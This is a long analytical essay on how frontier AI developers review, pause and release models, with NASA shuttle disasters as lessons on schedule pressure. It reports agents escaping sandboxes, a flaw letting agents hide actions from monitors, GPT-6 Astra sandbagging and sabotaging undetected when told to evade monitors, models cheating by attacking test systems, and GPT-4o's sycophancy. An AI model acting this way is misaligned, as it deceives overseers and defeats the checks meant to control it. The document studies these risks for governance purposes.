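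Developers often use one model to write training data for another, or to grade its answers. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports another OpenAI guideline, that developers should be able to trace all such uses of a misaligned model so that they can remove its effects. Without such records, a company could cancel a model and still train its successor on the cancelled model's output.

OpenAI has since built part of this procedure into its computer systems. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that authorises research jobs. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. The software that produces the model's output checks that the job is still authorised, and rejects every request if Control Room fails. Once somebody decides to stop a job, its output ends within 35 seconds.

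Reaching that decision can take much longer. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging suspicious activity. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the system first flagged it. The monitoring also adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored work uses.

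### The pauses of July to September 2026

OpenAI held back work on unreleased models several times that summer.

| Start | What OpenAI stopped | What had to happen before work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| July, after the Hugging Face breach | Use of frontier models in research jobs that could run code or reach the internet | A check of each job, and changes to some of them |
| Announced on 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release; the largest planned run for longer | Stronger, attack-tested environments and wider monitoring; for the largest run, also more evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
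| 20 September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, for 11 days | Repairs to the flaws that OpenAI's tests found, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |

The August pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped parts of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, so it paused partly because it was unsure what the model could do, long before anyone could buy it. The company also held many Astra jobs until their environments met a new security standard. This is a usable condition for resuming work because staff can check it one job at a time.

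The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI repaired its environments, then had teams of agents attack them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

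Most of the evidence for ending the September hold came from OpenAI itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in a separate review earlier that year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs. An outside check of the repairs would strengthen the case for ending such a hold, but it would also make the pause longer.

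In August, Anthropic claimed that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It still delayed training its next model in November, and InfoCom reports that it described the decision as independent of any safety incidents. Pausing before an incident is better than waiting for one to reveal a weakness. OpenAI learned how weak its sandboxes were only after a break-in at another company.

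### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic relies more on regular reports than on a review at each stage. It says its Risk Reports quantify risk "across all our deployed models". Whether that includes a model that only employees use depends on the meaning of "deployed". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. By that definition, a model that writes Anthropic's code is deployed even if no customer has access to it.

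This matters because Claude writes over 80 percent of that code, according to Transformer. In February 2026, Anthropic published a separate Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6. The company had concluded that the model couldn't yet automate AI research to the degree set out in its policy, but it found such automation increasingly hard to rule out with confidence. It had also promised a sabotage report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. These reports cover a danger that exists inside the company as well as outside it.

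OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a narrower scope. It covers released models, but it covers internal models only in some cases and only for risks that come from getting around human oversight. It seems not to cover an employee using an internal model to design a pathogen, though OpenAI's other rules might.

Reports that cover all of a developer's models can reveal a total risk that reviews of single models miss. If there is a small chance that the weights of each of five internal models will leak, a reviewer who sees only the fifth may consider the risk negligible. But Anthropic publishes its reports every three to six months, and employees could start using a new model the week after a report comes out. Version 3.3 of its policy, from May 2026, revised the rules for updates on individual models between reports, which should help if the updates come before internal use begins.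 A developer could reasonably combine a review before each stage with a regular report on the total risk.

### What reopens an approval

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that a safety case applies to a system in a given context. If either changes, the argument may no longer apply. Five kinds of event should therefore lead a developer to decide again. The first steps in this table are suggestions for the invented company.

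| Event | Example | First step, before the full review |
|---|---|---|
| New capability | Engineers train the model further, or connect it to a tool that orders laboratory supplies | Keep the approved version in service and hold the new one |
| Broken safeguard | Someone publishes a prompt that beats the filter | Switch off answers on the affected subject |
| Serious incident | Investigators trace an attack to the model | Restrict access until they know the cause |
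| Changed use | A customer wants the model to run a hospital's network | Hold the new use and allow the old ones |
| Fixed date | Six months have passed since the last review | Continue, but withdraw the model if nobody completes the review on time |

The company controls when some of these events happen, such as retraining a model or adding a tool, so it can require approval beforehand. Customers can also create a new capability, for instance by building a better scaffold, and then the company has to find out about it before it can decide again.

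Developers need to discover broken safeguards quickly. With access restricted to vetted customers, the invented company expects 40 serious attempts a year, which would cause 0.32 added events if every safeguard against misuse failed. If the company checked for such failures only every six months, it would discover one after three months on average. By then, the expected number of added events would be 0.08, four times the annual limit.

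A fixed review date is useful for changes too gradual for anyone to report. If new prompting techniques made a model 3 percent more useful to attackers each month, no single month's change would seem to justify a review, but after six months the model would be 19 percent more useful to them.

### OpenAI's review dates

OpenAI's governance framework sets dates as well as requiring a new assessment after material changes. Every six months, OpenAI determines whether to update its report on each of its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in any of three cases:

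- The model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the European code of practice.

The first exception depends only on the model. If its capabilities stayed the same while attackers learned to beat the filter, the six-monthly check would require no update. The rule on material changes might still apply, but only if someone had noticed the problem. The second exception is based on when OpenAI expects to launch a successor. If it expects to launch in three weeks and the launch slips by two months, the old report stays in force, and the framework has no rule for such a delay. The old model may also remain on sale after the new one arrives.

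OpenAI may run lighter tests between full assessments, for example when it updates a model or has reason to believe the model's risk has changed. These tests help it decide whether the model needs more safeguards or a new report. At least once every 12 months, it also reviews whether the framework itself is adequate. The six-monthly check is about whether to update a document, and that rule doesn't require anyone to decide again whether the model should stay on the market.

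Longer intervals between tests are sometimes better. Anthropic used to repeat its tests every three months, and once finished three days late because its staff wanted more time to draw out the model's abilities. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The change is reasonable, provided that a broken safeguard or a new capability can trigger an earlier review.

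### Taking a model back

A review is useful only if the developer can act on the result. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can disable a feature, restrict access, restore an older version or remove the model. Raj notes that OpenAI already has systems for taking down the models it serves to customers. In 2025 the company restored an older version of GPT-4o after a bad update.

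After a developer withdraws a model, attackers still have any instructions they copied from it, and anyone who stole the weights still has the model. Withdrawal can also cause harm, for instance to a hospital that uses the model to find flaws in its network. A developer can reduce that harm by keeping the previous approved version ready to take over, which also makes staff more willing to withdraw the new one.

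A developer that publishes weights can take down the download page but can't recall copies people have already downloaded, so its original decision has to allow for mistakes it discovers later.

Suppose the invented company has a much weaker model that would add an estimated 0.0128 events a year without any safeguards. There is a 10 percent chance that the true figure is ten times as high. If the company hosts the model, it will discover such an underestimate through new tests after three months and withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, people will use the model for five years regardless of the test results.

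| | Events in five years if the estimate is right | Events in five years if it is ten times too low | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 0.064 | 0.032 | 0.061 |
| Weights published | 0.064 | 0.640 | 0.122 |

Publishing the weights doubles the expected harm, although the model and the estimate are the same. The company would have to halve its limit for publication to accept no more risk than it does with the hosted model.

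The model may also become more dangerous as attackers find better scaffolds and ways to retrain it. If this raises the risk by 30 percent a year, the published model's risk passes the annual limit of 0.02 after about 20 months. To stay within the limit for all five years, the risk would have to start below about 0.0054 events a year, roughly a quarter of the limit. If the company hosted the model instead of publishing it, it could review the risk every six months and withdraw the model when necessary.

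The case for a stricter limit is weaker if attackers will soon have more capable models that are just as easy to misuse. The published model would then add little to the danger, so its marginal risk could fall even while its usefulness to attackers grows. The company can't count on this when it publishes the model, because the outcome depends on how well other developers protect their later models.

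A developer that wants to publish weights can host the model first and learn from several months of use, though this doesn't replace the retraining tests.

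## Launch dates, and rules that resist them

A company can easily promise in its framework to allow months of hosted use or four weeks of testing, and just as easily cut that time once it has told customers the launch date. The date can take priority over safety without anyone deciding that it should, because a manager can shorten one test, ask one objector for firmer evidence and grant one exception, and each choice looks reasonable by itself.

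### How a date changes the decision

The invented company's rewritten criterion requires 300 one-day projects by its own testers and 300 by outsiders, which takes thirty people four working weeks. If the engineers finish the model three weeks late and the launch date doesn't move, the testers have only one week.

| | Four weeks | One week |
|---|---|---|
| Projects per team | 300 | 75 |
| Upper bound on the success rate if every attack fails | 1% | 4% |
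| Chance that every attack fails when the true rate is 2% | 0.2% | 22% |

With 75 projects per team, the model can't meet the 1 percent limit even if no attack succeeds. But "no successful attacks" looks equally reassuring on a summary slide in both cases. If the true success rate is 2 percent, a team that tests for one week has about a one-in-five chance of seeing no successful attacks.

The burden of proof then shifts to any engineer who still has doubts. If a manager asks the engineer to show that the model is dangerous, the engineer would need results from the tests the manager cut.

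Suppose testers find that a safety filter fails in one rare language. Under the company's rules, a "safeguard failure" blocks the release until engineers fix it, while a "known limitation" goes on a list for the next version. Someone proposes calling the problem a known limitation, which would let the launch go ahead without reducing the risk.

The exception is then easy to renew, and after a few more launches new staff don't know that it ever was one.

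NASA went through versions of these steps before it lost two space shuttles, and both official inquiries published the evidence in unusual detail.

### Challenger

NASA planned to launch the space shuttle Challenger on the morning of 28 January 1986, with a forecast temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and hot gas had damaged these rings on earlier flights. According to the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, spoke with NASA by teleconference the evening before. They recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any flight.

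NASA's managers objected to the recommendation. George Hardy said it appalled him, but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He said NASA might have to wait until April to launch under it. Others asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern. He couldn't, because he didn't have the data, which he had been trying to get since October. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a launch at 75 degrees. Boisjoly answered that the leak on the coldest flight had been much worse.

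Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four managers present decided in favor of launching. When they read NASA their reasons, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger exploded 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

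Lund testified that his company had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that they could not have proved this, since five of the seals held even on this flight. The engineers had very little data on how the seals performed in the cold. Under NASA's usual rule, that was a reason to wait, but it became a reason to launch because the engineers now had to prove that the shuttle wasn't ready.

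In 1985, after a primary seal failed on one flight, NASA put a formal constraint on later launches, and Mulloy waived it six times in a row. The officials who approved Challenger's launch didn't know about the constraint, the waivers or the previous night's argument. The launch director testified that he wouldn't have launched below 53 degrees if he had known. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position, at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

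Later accounts have disputed how far bad communication explains the decision. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which reviewed the commission's work later in 1986, put more weight on years of poor technical decisions. The sociologist Diane Vaughan went further in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), arguing that engineers and managers following ordinary procedures had come, over several years, to accept damage that the design didn't allow. She called this the "normalization of deviance" and argued that the managers hadn't knowingly broken rules to keep to a schedule.

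Poor communication explains why the launch director didn't know about the objections, but not why Thiokol's managers, who had heard every one of them, went ahead. Vaughan's account better explains their decision, and the commission itself found that neither they nor NASA's booster managers thought the damage was critical. If she is right, a company can pass every warning to the right person and still make the same mistake, because that person has stopped thinking of the problem as dangerous.

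### Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return sixteen days later, and all seven of its crew died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traced some of the decisions before that flight to a later launch date, 19 February 2004, when NASA was due to launch Node 2, the section that would complete the American core of the International Space Station.

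The date came out of a planning exercise in 2001 and was realistic at the time. The station was late and over budget, and NASA wanted to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. Technical problems then used up the spare time, until NASA had to prepare and launch ten flights in under sixteen months. Typically, more than half the slides in the NASA chief's monthly briefing covered how many spare days remained. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the launch. Staff cut some tests, ran more tasks in parallel and planned to work through the holidays. By December 2002 the managers expected to be one or two months late, but they kept the target.

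In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank had come off another shuttle and damaged one of its boosters. NASA had classed every earlier loss it knew of from that part as an "In-Flight Anomaly", which meant somebody had to fix the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. This time managers called it an "action" and asked for a report by 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to fly on 10 November. They later moved the deadline past Columbia's flight as well. NASA therefore flew two missions before the report was due, and its rules no longer required anyone to discuss the foam at Columbia's final review.

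The safety office had estimated a 99 percent chance that foam wouldn't come off that part again. Investigators later found that it had come off on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10 percent. Those seven losses included Columbia's and two that NASA had missed. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss in two flights is 19 percent, compared with 2 percent on the safety office's figure. The presentation that justified flying also relied on earlier shuttles having lost foam and come home. The board quoted Feynman, who had written about Challenger that when engineers can't keep up with a schedule, "the criteria are altered so that flights may still be certified in time".

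Cowing (2003), in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*, quotes Admiral Harold Gehman, who led the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, as saying that every manager at NASA denied there was schedule pressure and every worker reported a lot of it. The board sided with the workers and called the date an "artificial requirement", but it said only that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers treated the foam. That caution is right. NASA had called foam damage an accepted risk as early as 1992, nine years before anyone chose the date, so the deadline probably made it easier for managers to keep accepting a risk they should not have accepted.

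The board recommended that NASA regularly check whether its deadlines were adding risk, and whether that risk was acceptable. Three years after the accident, NASA was again hurrying to finish the station and had delivered a redesigned fuel tank before it finished testing whether the tank was safe to fly, according to *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says*.

### Testing times at OpenAI

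GPT-4o was the first big test of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to a 2024 *Washington Post* report, reprinted in the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date, and testers squeezed the framework's evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. The company warned its Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to study the results.

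An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" but admitted that the launch had been stressful. A member of the team that ran the tests, speaking anonymously, said that a week was enough to complete them. The team had rehearsed and had booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, it had also agreed with the company's leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming. The team member still described the timing as "squeezed", and OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

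OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* records that outside red-teamers tested the model from early March to late June, several weeks past the launch. The later testing may have been partly for multimedia features that OpenAI had held back for more safety work, which would make the timing less alarming.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and TechBriefly (2025) adds that they found some worrying abilities only after two months. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes complaints that OpenAI had retrained only older, weaker models to bring out dangerous skills, and that it sometimes tested "checkpoints",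 unfinished versions that engineers then kept changing.

OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models and that automation had made testing faster. It said that no standard required the retraining tests and that it documented its methods openly. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

METR, an outside tester, said on the record that it had tested o3 and o4-mini, the models OpenAI released that month, in a relatively short time and with only simple scaffolds (TechCrunch, *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models*). It expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

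Calendar time is a crude measure of testing. A week of well-rehearsed tests can reveal more than a month in which little testing happens, and automated tests are much faster than human ones. But rehearsal helps only with tests that somebody has already designed, and the GPT-4 testers needed two months to find abilities that nobody had known to look for.

These reports describe practice in 2024 and 2025. Developers rarely publish how long their testers had, and the evidence from 2026 covers only parts of the process, so it doesn't give a total testing time to compare with GPT-4's six months. Less than a month passed between OpenAI's warning that Astra might have Critical cyber capability and its announcement that the model did. The embedded assessors clearly have more time than METR had with o3, but they don't clear particular releases.

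### Rules against schedule pressure

A company that fixes its criteria before it sees the results can't quietly loosen them to meet a date. Mulloy's complaint shows how this rule can backfire. NASA had no temperature limit for the joints, so a warning about cold looked like an attempt to change the rules at the last minute. Companies should therefore let anyone with new evidence propose a stricter limit up to the last day, but apply looser limits only from the next model onwards.

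With a minimum testing period, late engineering work delays the launch instead of shortening the tests. The period has to start when the engineers stop changing the model, or the company could use it up testing an early checkpoint. The rule also has to require a minimum amount of testing, or a company with a four-week minimum could comply by assigning only two testers. Even then, managers may treat the minimum as the normal length and resist any tester who asks for a fifth week.

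The company could also refuse to announce a date until it has approved the release. A launch is easier to postpone when customers don't know about it, and nobody has to explain the delay to the press. But an internal date can create much of the same pressure. OpenAI's party invitations and NASA's screensaver both went to employees. Customers also need some notice, so the company could approve the model, announce the date, and launch two weeks later.

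OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o also made it easier to block the new version, because the company could keep its launch date and release an older version instead. This works only if the older version has passed the same criteria and the company is willing to show it on stage.

The most important of these rules puts the burden of proof on the people who want to ship. NASA already had this rule, but the people on the Challenger call abandoned it in a few hours, and Lund didn't realise until days later. A company can make the rule harder to abandon by asking on the approval form, "What evidence shows that the risk is below the limit?" If nobody answers, or the answer is that the data are inconclusive, the model doesn't ship. The company also has to state on the form how much confidence is enough, since nobody can prove that a model is perfectly safe.

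Recording dissent can let the decider hear objections that would otherwise be lost as they pass through managers. On the call before the Challenger launch, participants were invited to disagree after Thiokol's managers had announced their position, and the engineers stayed silent. The next morning, NASA managers told William Lucas, the director of the centre responsible for the boosters, that some people had raised a concern and that the two sides had resolved it. He later said he would have objected if he had known that nearly all the engineers opposed the launch. Objections should therefore reach the decider in the objector's own words, before the recommendation does. However, cautious staff may object to everything to protect themselves, until the decider stops reading their objections.

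A named signature on each waiver makes someone accountable for it, but it can also reassure people who should keep asking questions. Thiokol faxed NASA a signed recommendation to launch, and Lucas cited it as a reason for not passing on the concern. The waiver form should list every earlier waiver for the same problem, so that the signer can see how many there have been. The signer should also be senior to the manager who wants the exception, since Mulloy had both imposed the constraint on the boosters and waived it.

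Pay is harder to fix. If the head of product gets a bonus for launching by the end of June, each extra week of testing in June could cost him money. The company can abolish such bonuses, at least for the people who test models or accept risks. But most of them probably own shares that would gain from a successful launch, and praise can work like pay. The Columbia board reported that NASA praised its staff for each extra day of margin they found, and that nobody wanted to be the one to admit the date was impossible. Paying reviewers for each model they block would create the opposite bias.

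### What delay costs

Launch dates also have uses. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called schedules "essential tools" for large organisations and thought that ambitious schedules were often a sign of health. A deadline makes a team choose which tests matter most and finish them. Waiting can be dangerous too. One reason not to delay the November 2002 shuttle was that the space station crew it was bringing home would otherwise have passed their 180-day limit in orbit.

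Delaying a model also withholds it from people who would use it well, including those who defend computer networks. Suppose the invented company's figures are for cyberattacks, and a rival's model already causes 0.16 events a year. If the new model would let defenders prevent a tenth of those, each month of delay allows about 0.0013 events they could have prevented. The restricted release would add about 0.0011 a month, so holding it back does slightly more harm than good. The open release would add about 0.0053 a month, four times what the defenders would prevent. In this example, the harm from delay is a good reason to release the restricted version promptly, but not to launch without the identity check.

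The benefit to defenders is as uncertain as any other number in the estimate, and the product team has a strong incentive to exaggerate it. The company should set this figure before the tests finish, in the same way as the risk limit. It should also count only the delay caused by testing. If slow engineering has already delayed a model by three weeks and testing adds a fourth, the company should count one week of delay to users.

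The other objection is that a release gate without a deadline can block a product without anyone having to justify the decision. If a reviewer keeps asking for more tests and never gives a final answer, the product team has no stated reasons to dispute and no identified problem to fix.

The remedy is to give the reviewers a deadline. The invented company could allow them ten working days after the last test to pass or fail the model in writing, with reasons. If they miss the deadline, an independent committee of the board takes over and has another five days. The model stays unreleased until someone approves it, even if both deadlines pass, and the reviewers can still reject it on the tenth day. The product team then knows when to expect an answer and can announce a launch date once the model is approved.

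## Release decisions of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough about five recent release decisions for outsiders to compare what each company did with its written rules. The five aren't a representative sample of the industry, because both companies say more about their releases than most developers do. Most of the evidence is also the companies' own account. The public will probably never learn if a developer abandons a model it never announced, or ships one after its advisers object in private.

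### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Ten days earlier, the company had published the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which covers an update only if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold. OpenAI sets these thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria, including that the harm be severe, not possible with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The framework was therefore unlikely to cover this update, which changed the chatbot's personality.

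OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, did include a rule against flattering users. Before a launch, staff ran automated tests, experts chatted with the model, and an A/B test compared it with the old version among a small share of users. Some safety tests could block a launch, but these mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured flattery.

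The new version did well in automated evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody could quantify this concern. Despite it, OpenAI chose to release the update to everyone without any special constraint.

The model turned out to flatter people, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published on 2 May, the company described the launch as "the wrong call".

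According to the same post, the update added a training reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and this probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because users often like agreeable answers, and the test measured the same approval that the model had just been trained to win. Only the expert testers were judging something other than user approval.

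OpenAI had no rule for what to do when testers and metrics disagreed, so it made a fresh judgement in this case. It then promised to treat deception, unreliability, hallucination and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give early feedback. The GPT-5 system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model that August, included scores for sycophancy.

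### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required ASL-3 protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below this threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

In one trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked people to draw up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet, and those who used the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 1.7 times as high. The trial tested only written plans, not whether people could produce a working weapon, so it couldn't show that Opus 4 was dangerous. But Anthropic could no longer rule out that danger, as it had for every earlier model.

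Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 protections, which it called a precautionary and provisional step. It released Sonnet 4 the same day under the weaker ASL-2 standard.

The constraints on Opus 4 were narrow. Anybody could use the model, but classifiers checked exchanges in real time and blocked a limited class of weapons questions. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief would need longer to copy the large file of model weights and staff would have more time to notice.

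Anthropic applied the same standard to later models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It never fully resolved the original doubt, and the ambiguous biology results were among its reasons for rewriting the policy in February 2026.

Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of a written rule deciding the outcome, but it is a weaker test than it looks for two reasons. First, Anthropic had the protections ready, so following the rule used some computing power and annoyed some biologists but did not hold up the launch. If the classifiers had needed another six months, the rule would have implied a six-month delay, and nobody knows whether the company would have accepted that. Second, Anthropic had edited the policy eight days before the release. The new version no longer required ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, which made the standard easier to meet just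 before it first applied.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Eleven months later, Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview, largely because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require the company to withhold the model, and the model's system card says that the decision did not stem from the policy.

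Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. In a test on known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, compared with two in several hundred attempts by the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6.

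On 7 April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, a programme that gave model access to large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The participants were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in widely used open-source code before attackers had anything comparable.

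Limiting release to approved organisations depends on controlling who has access, and it doesn't help much if one of their suppliers shares a password. News reports later that month said that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access through a contractor's environment, and Anthropic said it was investigating.

Anthropic later began offering one model in two forms, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, with different safeguards. This lets most users have a version of the model before the company can trust everyone with its full abilities. But the public version has those abilities too, so anyone who bypasses its safeguards gets roughly what the vetted customers have.

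The invented company should apply its limit of 0.02 events a year to such a pair as a whole, because the harm to victims is the same whichever version the attacker used. Its unsafeguarded model adds 0.008 events per serious attempt, and it expects 200 attempts a year. If the public version's safeguards let 1 percent through, that version adds 0.016 events a year. A vetted version with no filter would add the same amount from only two attempts a year (2 × 0.008), so its identity checks would have to turn away 99 percent of attackers to stay at that level. Each version would pass the limit on its own, but together they would add 0.032 events a year and fail.

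In the Mythos case too, the developer relied on a fresh judgement, which was stricter than its written rule. That reflects well on the people who made it, but it left outsiders with no stated criterion for judging when the restriction should end.

### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt development of a model with extreme cyber abilities, which it classes as Critical, until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It also called for "extreme caution" with models that it forecast would become Critical.

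On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in its forthcoming Astra model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after results came in over the previous few days.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August. All 20 were in V8, the JavaScript engine used by the Chrome browser. While working on them, Astra found and used two other, previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to get that rating.

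The evidence about the safeguards is harder to interpret. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, against 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that succeeded therefore fell by about four fifths, from 41 percent to 8.5 percent. Someone with ten such prompts would still have roughly a 60 percent chance of getting at least one answer, if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.915¹⁰). These figures don't measure the success rate against the complete product, which has further protections behind the refusals, including classifiers.

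The comparison with Sol may also favor Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacker models wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests to get past earlier GPT models, so those models would be expected to score lower. OpenAI tried to correct for this by taking half the prompts from an attacker whose work it hadn't used in training, and by running a separate test in which other attackers could read Astra's answers and change tactics. Astra passed that second test only if it resisted every attack within a set number of attempts. OpenAI says Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. The result is more relevant to a release decision because a real attacker doesn't stop after one refusal.

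OpenAI also tested whether Astra might do harm without a malicious user. It gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left them a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. According to the company's post of 1 September, Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement two days later, gives Sol's figure as 48 percent, perhaps because it counts a slightly different test or behaviour. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported that in simulations with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than Sol did.

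The most worrying result comes from OpenAI itself. Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The framework requires the argument for the safeguards to hold even against a model that can do this. OpenAI responds that Astra was following instructions and that it behaved better than Sol in other tests. The monitor is therefore a weaker second layer of protection, because it is least reliable when the first layer, the model's good behaviour, has already failed.

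OpenAI decided that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users. At launch, the model would help with defensive work such as checking code for weaknesses, but Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI blocked the creation of exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber features, and more defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak. Accounts that looked risky got a version that refused more requests. OpenAI also added a monitor that could pause or stop any task in which Astra used tools, and warned that it would sometimes interrupt legitimate users.

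Six days after the launch, OpenAI amended the system card to say that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI then loosened the restriction on cyber work in stages. On 5 November, it released GPT-6 Cyber, a Critical-rated model built to find and exploit flaws, to selected customers doing authorised security work. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI had used the model to find 81 serious flaws in Firefox and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. These results show why defenders want such a model and what an attacker with a stolen account could do with it.

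### The halt rule and the work on Astra

OpenAI never fully halted work on Astra. This is the sequence, set beside what the company had published by each date.

| Date in 2026 | Work on Astra and its successors | Published about the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses only the Astra work that falls short of new security controls | A list of controls, including isolated test environments, encryption and monitoring |
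| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest run on hold | Details of the monitoring, and a plan to rewrite the framework |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the largest run | No new edition of the framework |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical | An account of the two dangers that safeguards at this level must cover: malicious users and the model itself |
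| 3 September | OpenAI begins the release | The system card |

Under the controls, many Astra jobs were still on hold in mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Constantin reports that from 7 August OpenAI monitored every use of Astra with tools.

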